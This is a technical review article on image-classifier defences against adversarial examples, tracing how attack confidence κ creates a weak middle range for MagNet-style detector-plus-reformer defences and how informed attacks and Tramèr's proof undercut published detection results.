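High confidence makes an attack easier to detect if the detector's score keeps growing as the image moves further from normal and the detector treats high scores as suspicious. The kernel-density and Mahalanobis results support this, as do the ML-LOO results at κ = 50. Higher confidence doesn't help every detector that examines activations, since LID detection fell on CIFAR-10 even when the detector was trained at the matching κ.

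Higher confidence can hide an attack from detectors that look for uncertainty or for a change in the final probabilities. These detectors work best when the wrong class leads by little, or when the detector's own transformation can still undo the attack. Once the confidence parameter κ is high enough to defeat that transformation, the wrong prediction stays stable. If such a detector is combined with a similar reformer, both may fail on the same images.

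## Combining a detector and a reformer: the weak middle range

Reformers work best against low-confidence attacks, and detectors that measure how far an image lies from clean images work best against high-confidence ones. A defence with both should cover every confidence level κ if, as κ rises, the detector starts to work before the reformer stops working. Meng and Chen built MagNet on this idea in 2017. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) still names it first among detectors based on reconstruction.

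### How MagNet works

MagNet leaves the classifier unchanged and places autoencoders in front of it. Meng and Chen train the autoencoders to minimise the squared difference between each clean image and its rebuilt version. They use only clean images for both the training and the thresholds, so they never tune the defence to a particular attack or κ.

Each incoming image goes through up to three steps:

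1. One or more detectors rebuild the image and measure the reconstruction error. MagNet rejects the image if any error is above its threshold.
2. Other detectors run the classifier on both the image and its rebuilt version. MagNet rejects the image if the two sets of probabilities differ too much.
3. If the image passes every detector, the reformer, which is also an autoencoder, rebuilds it. The classifier's answer for the rebuilt image is the final answer.

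The reformer therefore processes every image that the detectors let through, including the clean ones.

The second step is there because a small adversarial change produces a small reconstruction error. Meng and Chen noticed that the classifier's predictions could still differ a great deal before and after rebuilding. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q with average M, it is

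½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 when P and Q are identical and about 0.69 when they have no class in common.

This score saturates at high confidence, as the feature-squeezing score does, so Meng and Chen use a temperature of 10 in one detector and 40 in another.

They set up MagNet differently for the two datasets:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
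| Reconstruction-error detectors | two, using L1 and L2 | one, using L1 |
| Prediction-comparing detectors | none | two, at temperatures 10 and 40 |
| False positive rate allowed | 0.1% for each detector | 0.5% for reconstruction error, 1% for each of the others |
| Clean accuracy without MagNet | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| Clean accuracy with MagNet | 99.1% | 86.8% |

The three CIFAR-10 detectors together would reject at most about 2.5% of clean images, and only if they never flagged the same one, so the reformer probably causes at least 1.3 points of the 3.8-point loss in clean accuracy. This estimate fits the results for eight other autoencoders that Meng and Chen trained for a separate test, which lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 to 1.9 points when used as reformers without a detector.

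The autoencoders are small, with only three filters (learned patterns that the network looks for) in most layers. The MNIST reformer halves the image's width and height and then restores them, which forces it to discard some detail. The CIFAR-10 version never shrinks the image, so it could in principle learn to copy its input, including any adversarial changes. Meng and Chen discouraged this by adding slight random noise to the training images and teaching the network to remove it.

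### The original results

Meng and Chen tested MagNet with oblivious, untargeted Carlini–Wagner attacks, at κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. Attackers who know about MagNet defeat it almost every time, as Carlini and Wagner found in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017).

The attack succeeded on nearly every image at every confidence level κ when MagNet was not used. MagNet kept defence accuracy above 99% on MNIST and above 80% on CIFAR-10 at all these levels.

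When the two components are measured separately on CIFAR-10, the reformer repairs fewer images as κ rises and the detectors reject more. Defence accuracy is high at both ends of the range and dips in between, where the reformer is already failing and the detectors do not yet reject enough images to compensate. Meng and Chen call the dip a window of opportunity for the attacker. They expected one on MNIST too, and suggest that it did not appear because the classifier and MagNet were strong enough there.

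An attacker has reasons to prefer either end of the confidence range. The slides for the talk *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* describe low-confidence examples as less noticeable and high-confidence ones as more transferable. But a confidence level in the middle may work best against MagNet.

Meng and Chen also varied the temperature of the prediction-comparing detector on CIFAR-10. The detector caught more low-confidence attacks at low temperatures and more high-confidence attacks at high temperatures. This matches the two-class example of saturation.

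MagNet can also do better against a stronger attack when the attack has no κ setting. Against an iterative gradient attack on CIFAR-10, its defence accuracy was 76.3% with an L2 budget of 0.25 and 83.3% with a budget of 0.5, even though the larger budget did more damage to the undefended classifier.

The results for other attacks on MNIST are less informative. Defence accuracy was above 99% for nine of the ten attacks that Meng and Chen tried, but six of the ten were so weak that the undefended classifier still got more than 70% of the images right.

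### Why the middle is weak

The linear model shows how the dip arises. With a clean margin of 6, a gain of 10 logits per unit of distance and a reformer that removes 70% of the change, repair fails above κ = 14, where the distance is 2.0. Suppose the detector rejects images at a distance above 2.4, which the attack reaches at κ = 18:

| κ | Distance | Reformer | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
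| 0 | 0.6 | repairs | misses | stopped |
| 10 | 1.6 | repairs | misses | stopped |
| 16 | 2.2 | fails | misses | attack succeeds |
| 20 | 2.6 | fails | rejects | stopped |
| 40 | 4.6 | fails | rejects | stopped |

Every attack with κ between 14 and 18 gets past both the detector and the reformer. In practice the detector would use a threshold of 1.68 on the reconstruction error, which in this model is 0.7 times the distance.

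The defender can close the gap by lowering the distance threshold from 2.4 to 2.0, so that detection starts where repair stops. This causes more false alarms. If 0.1% of clean images score above 2.4 and 2% score above 2.0, the detector goes from rejecting 10 of every 10,000 clean images to rejecting 200.

Better repair would also close the gap. Removing 75% of the change instead of 70% raises the reformer's repair limit to 18. But if the stronger repair also cuts the clean margin from 6 to 5, the limit falls back to 14 and the gap is as wide as before.

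In this example, the defence stops either every attack or none, depending on κ. Real results show a dip because images differ. Keeping the same reformer and detector but changing the clean margin gives:

| Clean margin | Repair fails above κ = | Detection starts at κ = | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 22 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 20 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| 8 | 18.7 | 16 | none |

If a test set has equal numbers of these four kinds of image, defence accuracy is 100% at κ = 0, 50% at κ = 12 and 25% at κ = 16. It then rises to 50% at κ = 19 and 100% at κ = 24.

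When the classifier's margin on the clean image is small, the gap widens at both ends. The image can stay misclassified after repair even if less of the adversarial change survives, and the attack can reach a given κ with a smaller change to the image. This may be why the dip is deeper on CIFAR-10, where the classifier makes more mistakes on clean images and is less confident in its predictions. Meng and Chen likewise attribute MagNet's lower scores on CIFAR-10 to the weaker classifier.

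### The 2018 re-test

Lu and colleagues (a different group from SafetyNet's) repeated the test in 2018 and added the elastic-net attack. They trained their own MagNet using the published settings, with advice from Meng, but couldn't make it as strong as the original. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was also weaker, with 86.9% clean accuracy compared with the original's 90.6%, which may explain part of the difference.

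They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, again obliviously, and raised κ in steps of 5. These were the most successful settings of each attack:

| Dataset | Attack | κ | Attack success rate | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 15 | 10% | 1.48 |
| MNIST | Elastic-net | 15 | 90.2% | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 20 | 52% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Elastic-net | 15 | 79.8% | 0.81 |

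Even the Carlini–Wagner attack did far better than in the original test, where it always succeeded on fewer than 20% of CIFAR-10 images. MagNet had stopped 90% of attacks on MNIST, but it stopped about 10% of elastic-net attacks, even though the attacker did not know that MagNet existed.

MagNet's detectors have also done badly elsewhere. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared several detectors at a false positive rate of 5%. On two CIFAR-10 networks, MagNet caught 5.2% and 9.8% of examples from an attack that changes a few influential pixels. The first figure is no better than flagging images at random. These results cover only detection, so a reformer might still have repaired some of the images that got through.

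Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, give defence accuracy at each κ for what appears to be the same MagNet, since the clean accuracies match exactly. The elastic-net attack in this table uses an L1 weight β of 0.1:

| κ | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | MNIST, elastic-net | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, elastic-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
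| 0 | 98.7% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 11.7% | 50.3% | 26.4% |
| 15 | 90.0% | 9.7% | not tested | not tested |
| 20 | 91.4% | 12.1% | 48.0% | 26.8% |
| 30 | 96.2% | 22.5% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 33.1% | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| 60 | not tested | not tested | 89.6% | 71.7% |
| 80 | not tested | not tested | 97.3% | 90.4% |

The dip appears in all four columns, including on MNIST, where Meng and Chen expected it but did not see it. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, the two ends of the range are almost equal, at 98.7% and 98.5%, so testing only the ends would miss the drop to 90.0% between them.

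### How the norm changes the dip

Defence accuracy is lowest at about the same κ for both attacks, at 15 on MNIST and between 10 and 20 on CIFAR-10. The attacks differ in how deep the dip is and how wide a range of κ it covers. On MNIST at κ = 40, accuracy is back to its starting level against the Carlini–Wagner attack but still only 33.1% against the elastic-net attack. On CIFAR-10, it passes 80% again by κ = 50 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, but not until κ = 70 for the elastic-net attack.

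The dip also occurs at different L2 distances for the two attacks. In the re-test, successful elastic-net examples were on average nearly twice as far from their originals as successful Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST, and more than six times as far on CIFAR-10. The averages cover different images because each includes only successful attacks, but this selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A detector that responded only to L2 distance should have caught the elastic-net examples more easily.

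The L1 distances would help settle which norm matters, but the ones Lu and colleagues printed are unreliable. Several are smaller than the L2 distances for the same examples, which is impossible under the usual definitions.

Lu and colleagues attribute the elastic-net attack's success to its shrinkage step. The linear model suggests how this could hurt both of MagNet's components at once. The reformer and the reconstruction-error detector both depend on ρ, the share of the change that an autoencoder removes. If the autoencoder reproduces a few strong changes more faithfully than many weak ones, ρ is lower for the elastic-net attack. Keeping the error threshold at 1.68 gives:

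| Share removed (ρ) | Repair fails above κ = | Detection starts at κ = | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 | 15 | none |
| 0.7 | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 22 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 27.6 | 21.6 |

Lowering ρ from 0.7 to 0.5 makes the gap more than five times as wide. The part of the attack's change to the input that the autoencoder copies still pushes the classifier towards the wrong class, and it adds nothing to the reconstruction error. MagNet's detector and reformer are therefore less independent than they seem. Each makes up for the other's weakness when κ changes, but both fail when the attack finds changes that autoencoders preserve.

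Nobody in these studies measured ρ for the two attacks, so this remains a hypothesis. But it fits the long recovery on MNIST, where MagNet uses only reconstruction error for detection.

### Extra detectors and larger autoencoders

Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen MagNet. On MNIST, they added the two detectors that compare predictions, which the original MagNet had used only on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, they enlarged the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256.

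They ran the elastic-net attack with four values of β, from 0.001 to 0.1. They also used two rules for choosing the final image from the successful candidates found during the search: the lowest combined L1 and L2 penalty, or the lowest L1 distance. The table gives the highest success rate at any κ, first for the smallest β under the combined rule, where the attack is closest to Carlini–Wagner, and then for the best of all the settings:

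| Dataset | Version of MagNet | Clean accuracy | Success with β = 0.001 | Best success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Default | 99.13% | 46.2% | 90.2% |
| MNIST | Extra detectors | 97.75% | 7.5% | 55.6% |
| MNIST | 256 filters | 99.24% | 31.2% | 94.3% |
| MNIST | Both changes | 97.55% | 1.9% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Default | 83.33% | 69.2% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 filters | 83.40% | 55.6% | 93.7% |

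The paper's discussion gives success rates of about 40%, 70% and 50% for the strengthened MNIST versions, but its tables contain the higher figures shown here.

The extra detectors helped most, and they also raised defence accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack above 96% at every κ tested. But they caused more clean MNIST images to be misclassified or rejected (2.25%, up from 0.87%), and more than half of the best elastic-net attacks still succeeded.

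Larger autoencoders cut the attack's success rate on both datasets when β = 0.001, but at the attack's best settings they raised it by 4 percentage points on MNIST and 14 on CIFAR-10. At those settings on MNIST, the attack also succeeded more often against the version with both larger autoencoders and extra detectors than against the one with extra detectors alone. A larger autoencoder rebuilds images more accurately, and this may include rebuilding strong, concentrated adversarial changes. A defender who had tested only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have counted the larger autoencoders as a clear improvement.

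The error measure Meng and Chen used to train the autoencoders doesn't explain the weakness. They minimised squared error, which is tied to L2 distance. Lu and colleagues trained new versions to minimise absolute error, which is tied to L1, and these still stopped the Carlini–Wagner attack on both datasets but failed against the elastic-net attack.

Hsu and colleagues added a different detector, which estimates how much information the predictions before and after rebuilding have in common. They set its threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.5%. On MNIST, the detector raised defence accuracy against the elastic-net attack from 9.7% to 41.8% at κ = 15, but made no difference at κ = 0 and added 4.8 percentage points at κ = 40. On CIFAR-10, it added at most 3.8 points.

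On MNIST, the new detector raised defence accuracy against the same elastic-net attack by 32 percentage points at κ = 15, where it had been lowest. The lowest accuracy was now 32.9%, at κ = 30. Because an attacker could switch to κ = 30, the worst-case gain was only 23 percentage points.

### Which images the reformer should see

Defence accuracy counts a rejected attack as a complete success. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that rejection can cause problems, because a self-driving car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to step in. They found that, for 99.3% of the MNIST test images, a defence with a good score would reject at least one altered version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02. They propose penalising a defence for rejecting small changes, which it should be able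 to classify correctly, and penalising it less or not at all for rejecting large ones.

This scoring suits MagNet's split between reformer and detector. In the linear example, the reformer repairs changes up to a distance of 2.0 and the detector rejects those above 2.4. Lowering the detection threshold to 1.0 would close the gap and bring defence accuracy to 100% at every κ. But the detector would then reject every attack with κ between 4 and 14, all of which the reformer could have repaired. A penalty for rejecting changes smaller than 2.0 would count those rejections against the defence.

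Some later defences send suspicious images to the reformer instead of rejecting them. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) passes images that look clean straight to the classifier and removes noise from the rest. Clean images then mostly avoid the damage caused by repair, and the system always gives an answer.

In this arrangement, the detector now has to catch low-confidence attacks, because they are the only ones the reformer can repair. The arrangement would fail at every κ with the detector and reformer from the linear example. Below κ = 18, the detector misses the attack, so nothing repairs it. Above κ = 18, the detector catches the attack, but the reformer can no longer repair it.

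A detector that compares predictions is better suited to this, because it responds most strongly when rebuilding the image restores the original class. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020) uses one autoencoder for both detection and correction. It is trained to preserve the classifier's predictions on clean images, not the pixels. Vacanti and Van Looveren argue that an autoencoder trained on squared error, like MagNet's, is not trained to remove a small adversarial change, since it learns to copy its input.

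Against an oblivious Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, their autoencoder restored accuracy to 80.5% on a ResNet-56 network that scored 93.2% on clean images. The same design trained on squared error reached only 16.5%, but this comparison probably exaggerates its weakness against attacks. It scored between 16.2% and 16.6% against all five attacks in the test, whatever their type or strength, which suggests that the network classified its rebuilt images poorly even without an attack. On a simpler CIFAR-10 network the gap was much smaller, with 75.5% for their autoencoder and 60.2% for the squared-error version.

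Vacanti and Van Looveren didn't vary κ, but they tested their score on images damaged by noise, blur and similar corruptions. Among images the classifier got wrong because of the damage, the average score fell slightly as the damage grew worse. Detection of gradient attacks, however, improved slightly with a larger budget. If high confidence does weaken the score, the reformer can't compensate, because it receives only the images that the score has flagged.

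*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes a way to repair flagged images by attacking them again. The method pushes an image away from its current class until the classifier's answer changes, then takes the new answer as the original class. It relies on the adversarial example lying just past the boundary with the correct class. Morimoto and colleagues report that examples further from the boundary remain difficult to repair. Setting a high κ is a direct way to produce such examples.

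## What changes when the attacker knows the defence

Raising κ makes an oblivious attack change the image more, but still in whatever direction fools the undefended classifier with the least distortion. An attacker who knows the defence can look for other directions, including ones that the reformer doesn't correct and the detector doesn't measure. A defence can therefore stop an oblivious attack at every κ and still fail against a smaller change from an attacker who knows how it works.

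### One path among many

Suppose an attack can add two patterns to an image, A and B, each spread over many pixels. The correct class leads by 6 logits on the clean image, and the wrong class gains 8 logits per unit of A and 6 per unit of B. The Carlini–Wagner attack mixes A and B in the ratio 8 to 6, which gains 10 logits per unit of L2 distance. The defender's autoencoder removes all of A and keeps B unchanged, so the reconstruction error equals the amount of A. The detector rejects any image with an error above 1.2.

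| Attack | Distance | Lead before repair | Lead after repair | Reconstruction error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious, κ = 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −3.8 | 0.48 | repaired |
| Oblivious, κ = 4 | 1.0 | 4 | −2.4 | 0.80 | repaired |
| Oblivious, κ = 10 | 1.6 | 10 | −0.2 | 1.28 | rejected |
| Oblivious, κ = 20 | 2.6 | 20 | 3.4 | 2.08 | rejected |
| Informed, B only | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | succeeds |

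No confidence level κ defeats this defence. Detection starts at κ = 9 and repair works until κ = 10.7, so every attack in a sweep over κ is either repaired or detected, and the defence accuracy is 100%. But an attacker who knows the defence can succeed at a distance of 1.1, using only B.

Raising κ makes an attack harder to repair but easier to detect. An attacker who knows the defence has to evade it as well as fool the classifier, which may require a larger distance or, if the distance is fixed, reduce the success rate. In the example, this attacker needs a distance of just over 1.0 instead of 0.6, and no test that only varies κ would reveal that figure.

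In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested a simple defence that blurs an image by averaging each 3 by 3 block of pixels. Blurring stopped 80% of their low-confidence examples from fooling the classifier. To get past it by raising κ, they had to triple the distance from the original image, which in the linear model means that blurring removed two thirds of the change. When they instead attacked the blur and the classifier together, as if they were one network, the average distance was no larger than it had been without the blur.

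### MagNet against informed attackers

Meng and Chen expected MagNet to fail against an attacker who knows all its parameters, because an autoencoder followed by a classifier is just another classifier. In their own test, every example made with knowledge of the reformer's parameters defeated the reformer. They proposed that the defender instead train several autoencoders and pick one at random for each session or each image, so that the attacker doesn't know which is in use. Meng and Chen trained the autoencoders together with an objective that favoured departures from the group's average output, which made them somewhat less accurate at rebuilding images.

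They tested this idea with eight autoencoders, at κ = 0 and without the detectors. Choosing an autoencoder at random raised accuracy on the adversarial examples from 0% to about 80%. The defence depends on examples made for one autoencoder failing on the others. If every example fooled exactly one of the eight, the defender would pick that one an eighth of the time, and accuracy could reach 87.5%. But examples made at κ = 0 are the least likely to transfer, so this was the easiest setting for this defence. Removing the detectors made the test harder, since the detectors might have caught some of the remaining 20%.

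In November 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked the complete defence in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own instead of using the defender's, and searched for images that would fool the classifier after any of their reformers and pass all of their detectors. To allow for differences between their copies and the real defence, they made their own detectors stricter, with a false positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, and set κ to 1.

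The attack on MagNet succeeded on 99% of MNIST images at an average L2 distance of 2.25, compared with 1.64 for the undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on every image at an average distance of 0.45, compared with 0.30. MagNet increased the average distance by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner didn't tune their settings, so a more careful attack might succeed with smaller changes to the images.

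Distance can't explain why this attack succeeded where oblivious ones had failed. On the MNIST network that Sharma and Chen attacked, untargeted examples reached an average distance of 2.47 at κ = 20, and MagNet originally stopped more than 99% of oblivious attacks at that confidence level. The networks differ, but the distances are similar. The direction changed, and so did the meaning of κ. An oblivious attack measures the lead on the undefended classifier, while this one measured it after repair. A κ of 1 here is a small allowance for imperfect copies, so it isn't comparable to a κ of 40 in an oblivious attack.

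The same paper defeats APE-GAN, a reformer that uses a generative network instead of an autoencoder. The adversarial images were on average further from the originals after "repair" than before, so an informed attack can make a reformer add to the damage.

### Ten detectors and three combined defences

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and found that six worked much less well than their designers believed, even against an oblivious attack. Against informed attacks, five made the classifier no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple datasets.

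*Adversarial Example Defenses* asks whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. It covers feature squeezing, a group of classifiers that specialise in easily confused classes, and three unrelated detectors that reject an image if any one of them flags it. Informed attacks succeeded against all three combinations on every image tested. The table gives the average L2 distance that the attacks needed, with the ten-detector study in the first four rows:

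| Defence | Dataset | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Network attached to inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Specialist classifiers | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors together | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
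| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

Dropout uncertainty, the detector that switches off random units and checks whether the predictions vary, did best overall. On CIFAR-10 it raised the distance about fivefold, to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed because the detector's score depends on probabilities, which gave the optimiser poor guidance. The detector still caught 60% of examples. A second attack, designed to cause a wrong answer under many random settings at once, succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have overestimated the detector's robustness.

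Higher confidence still helps an attacker who knows how a defence works but lacks its parameters. On MNIST, 90% of the examples made against one copy of the dropout detector also fooled another copy. Carlini and Wagner raised this to 98% by increasing the distortion by 15%.

Transfer also helps explain why combining detectors helps so little. Examples made against the network attached to inner layers also fooled the kernel-density detector 92% of the time and another detection network 51% of the time. Examples made against the kernel-density detector fooled the two detection networks only 21% and 18% of the time. An attacker who beats the hardest detector may therefore get past the others with little extra work.

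The feature-squeezing distances are probably higher than an attacker needs. The MNIST figure of 4.76 is larger than the 3.59 that Sharma and Chen's oblivious attack needed at κ = 40, where it got past a much stricter threshold on 87% of images. The informed attack left out the rounding step when it computed its direction, because rounding gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. The CIFAR-10 results also suggest a poor search, because rounding alone seemed to require a distance of 0.95, more than the 0.60 for rounding and smoothing combined. An image can pass the combined detector only if rounding hardly changes its prediction, so it should defeat rounding alone as well. The distance found by an informed attack is only an upper bound on what an attacker needs.

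### Trapping the attacker between two tests

A more ambitious combination uses two tests designed so that an attack that passes one fails the other. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector of this kind. It is based on two properties of clean images that seem to conflict. Random noise rarely changes the class a model assigns to a clean image, yet a small change in the right direction does.

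The noise test adds random noise to the image and measures how much the class probabilities change. An adversarial example just past the boundary should fail this test. The boundary test attacks the incoming image and counts the steps needed to change its class. An example deep inside the wrong class should need too many steps. The noise test therefore covers low values of κ, and the boundary test covers high values.

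Yu and colleagues ran an attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that tried to fool the classifier and pass the noise test. After about 100 steps, the adversarial images' noise scores began to overlap with those of clean images. At almost the same point, the number of steps to another class began to separate the two groups. They then attacked both tests together, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.1. With the detector set to reject 20% of clean images, the detection rates for a gradient attack were:

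| Step size of the attack | Noise test alone | Boundary test alone | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise test, it got worse at passing the boundary test. The full detector always caught at least 49% of adversarial images, whereas rejecting images at random would catch 20%. Feature squeezing caught almost none under the same conditions. Yu and colleagues concluded that an informed attacker faces a fundamental trade-off between the two tests.

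A better attack overturned this conclusion. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences and got past all of them, though nearly all had originally been tested against informed attackers. They suspected that Yu and colleagues' attack had failed because it pursued four goals at once with only one adjustable weight, so misclassification crowded out the other three.

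They also found that the steps in the boundary test had no fixed length, because each one depended on the slope of a loss built on probabilities. That slope can be close to 1 near the boundary and below 0.00001 when the classifier is confident. The step count therefore partly measured saturated confidence instead of distance to the boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues' own attack started from a confident adversarial example and searched the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and to below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. On both datasets, the attack stayed within the limits that Yu and colleagues had set.

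As with MagNet, the weakness was at intermediate confidence levels, where some images withstand noise but are still close enough to the boundary to look normal. This time, testing at different confidence levels could have given some sign of the problem, but probably not at the usual spacing. Even a search of 1,000 points along the line sometimes missed one that a finer search found. An informed attacker can also choose a different point for each image, while a sweep applies the same κ to all of them.

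Another of the thirteen defences shows how little confidence an informed attack may need. It trains a separate detector for each class and uses the one for the class the classifier reports. The original informed attack wasted effort on raising the scores of all the wrong-class detectors. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class, gave it a small lead in the classifier, and spent the rest of the permitted change on that class's detector. This lowered the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%. Because the defence never checked the classifier's confidence, a larger lead would have used up more of the permitted change without helping the attack.

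### Staying hidden or staying wrong

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested a detector based on how stable a model's predictions are. The detector makes six mild changes to an image, such as a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Its stability score combines how often the predicted class stays the same with how little the top probability moves. They compared it with simpler detectors, including one that treats a low top probability as suspicious.

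They attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, first without regard to any detector. A larger budget allows a more confident error. The AUC figures were:

| Detector | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 37% | 11% | 2% |
| Stability | 83% | 80% | 73% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72% | 80% | 88% |

The top-probability detector did far worse than chance because the classifier was more confident about attacked images than about clean ones. As the budget grew, the same attacks on the same networks became harder for the stability detector to recognise and easier for the Mahalanobis detector. The third premise of the 2017 argument therefore held for one detector and failed for the other two.

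Kalita and Singh then gave the attacker knowledge of the stability detector. On four of the networks, they ran an attack that sought both a wrong answer and a stable one, and varied the weight on stability:

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the class | AUC of the stability detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 81% |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 67% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 9% |
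| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 67% |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 5% |

At the highest weight, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but few of them still fooled the classifier. With the distance fixed, an attacker who knows the defence has to accept a lower success rate to avoid detection.

The lowest AUC figures overstate how well successful attacks evade detection, because they compare clean images with all attacked images, and at a weight of 5 more than 90% of the attacks had failed to change the class. A more useful measure compares only the attacked images with each other. Those the classifier got wrong were still less stable than those it got right, and the stability score separated the two groups with an AUC of 79% to 87% at every weight.

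Even so, this may be a limit of this particular attack rather than of attackers in general. Kalita and Singh tried only one objective, with three weights. Much like Yu and colleagues' attack, it adds competing goals together. They did not test stronger objectives and do not claim that the detector is robust.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

There might still be a detector that no informed attacker could evade. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that building one would also solve much of the problem of robust classification.

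Call a detector robust on an image x up to distance ε if it accepts x and gives the right class, and if it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an altered image x′, the new classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts x′, report the class that it gives.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and report the class of that image.

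This classifier is right for every x′ within ε/2 of x. The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x. The detector gives the right class to every image it accepts within that distance.

Tramèr proves that a detector robust up to ε yields a classifier robust up to ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse: a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε by rejecting any image that lies within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. Detection is thus easier than classification by a factor of two in distance.

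The result holds only if the distance measure obeys the triangle inequality. L1, L2 and L∞ do, but some measures of the size of an adversarial sticker do not. The detector must also accept clean images and classify them correctly. The main limitation is that the search in the second step is far too slow to run on a neural network, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier or rule out robust detectors.

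Tramèr's result is a weaker argument against a particular detector if unlimited computing at classification time would make robust classifiers much easier to build. Tramèr knew of no method that uses extra computing this way, and cites evidence that the main constraint is a shortage of training data. Someone who finds such a method could accept a strong detection result without surprise.

Tramèr used the proof to check the published results of 14 detectors. The results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. For example, Ma and colleagues' LID results on MNIST implied at least 99% accuracy against every change up to an L2 distance of 2.1, while the best classifier reached 72% at that distance. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, so weak testing was a likelier explanation than an accidental breakthrough.

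A modest claim can pass this check and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues' detector missed 51% of attacks in the worst case and rejected 20% of clean images. After subtracting both figures and the classifier's ordinary errors, Tramèr calculated a robust accuracy of at least 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier at half the distance. That small lead gave little reason for suspicion, but the 2020 attack had already reduced the detector's robust accuracy to below 1%.

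Results with a mathematical guarantee closely fit the factor of two. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, and one detector had a proven accuracy of 37% against changes of up to twice that size, 8/255.

The proof covers every change within a given distance and does not involve the parameter κ. A sweep over κ tests only a few such changes for each image, all chosen without regard to the defence. MagNet's original results on MNIST are plausible for those changes. If they held for every change of the same size, they would imply a classifier of the kind that Tramèr found nobody had built.

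## Reporting a defence across the whole range of confidence

A defence has failed if an oblivious attack beats it at any κ. Someone who tests a single level can easily miss this, because the attacker chooses κ and the tester doesn't know in advance which level suits the attacker best. Even a defence that stops an oblivious attack at every κ may still fail against an attacker who knows about the defence.

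Most attack settings don't cause this difficulty. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that moving most settings in one direction always makes an attack stronger. For example, more steps of gradient descent rarely weaken an attack. They advise testers in doubt to pick the stronger setting.

That advice doesn't work for κ once a defence includes a detector, which may catch more attacks as κ rises. Sharma and Chen recommend testing with the strongest attack whose images still look like the originals. This would have shown that feature squeezing fails at high confidence, but it would have missed MagNet's dip.

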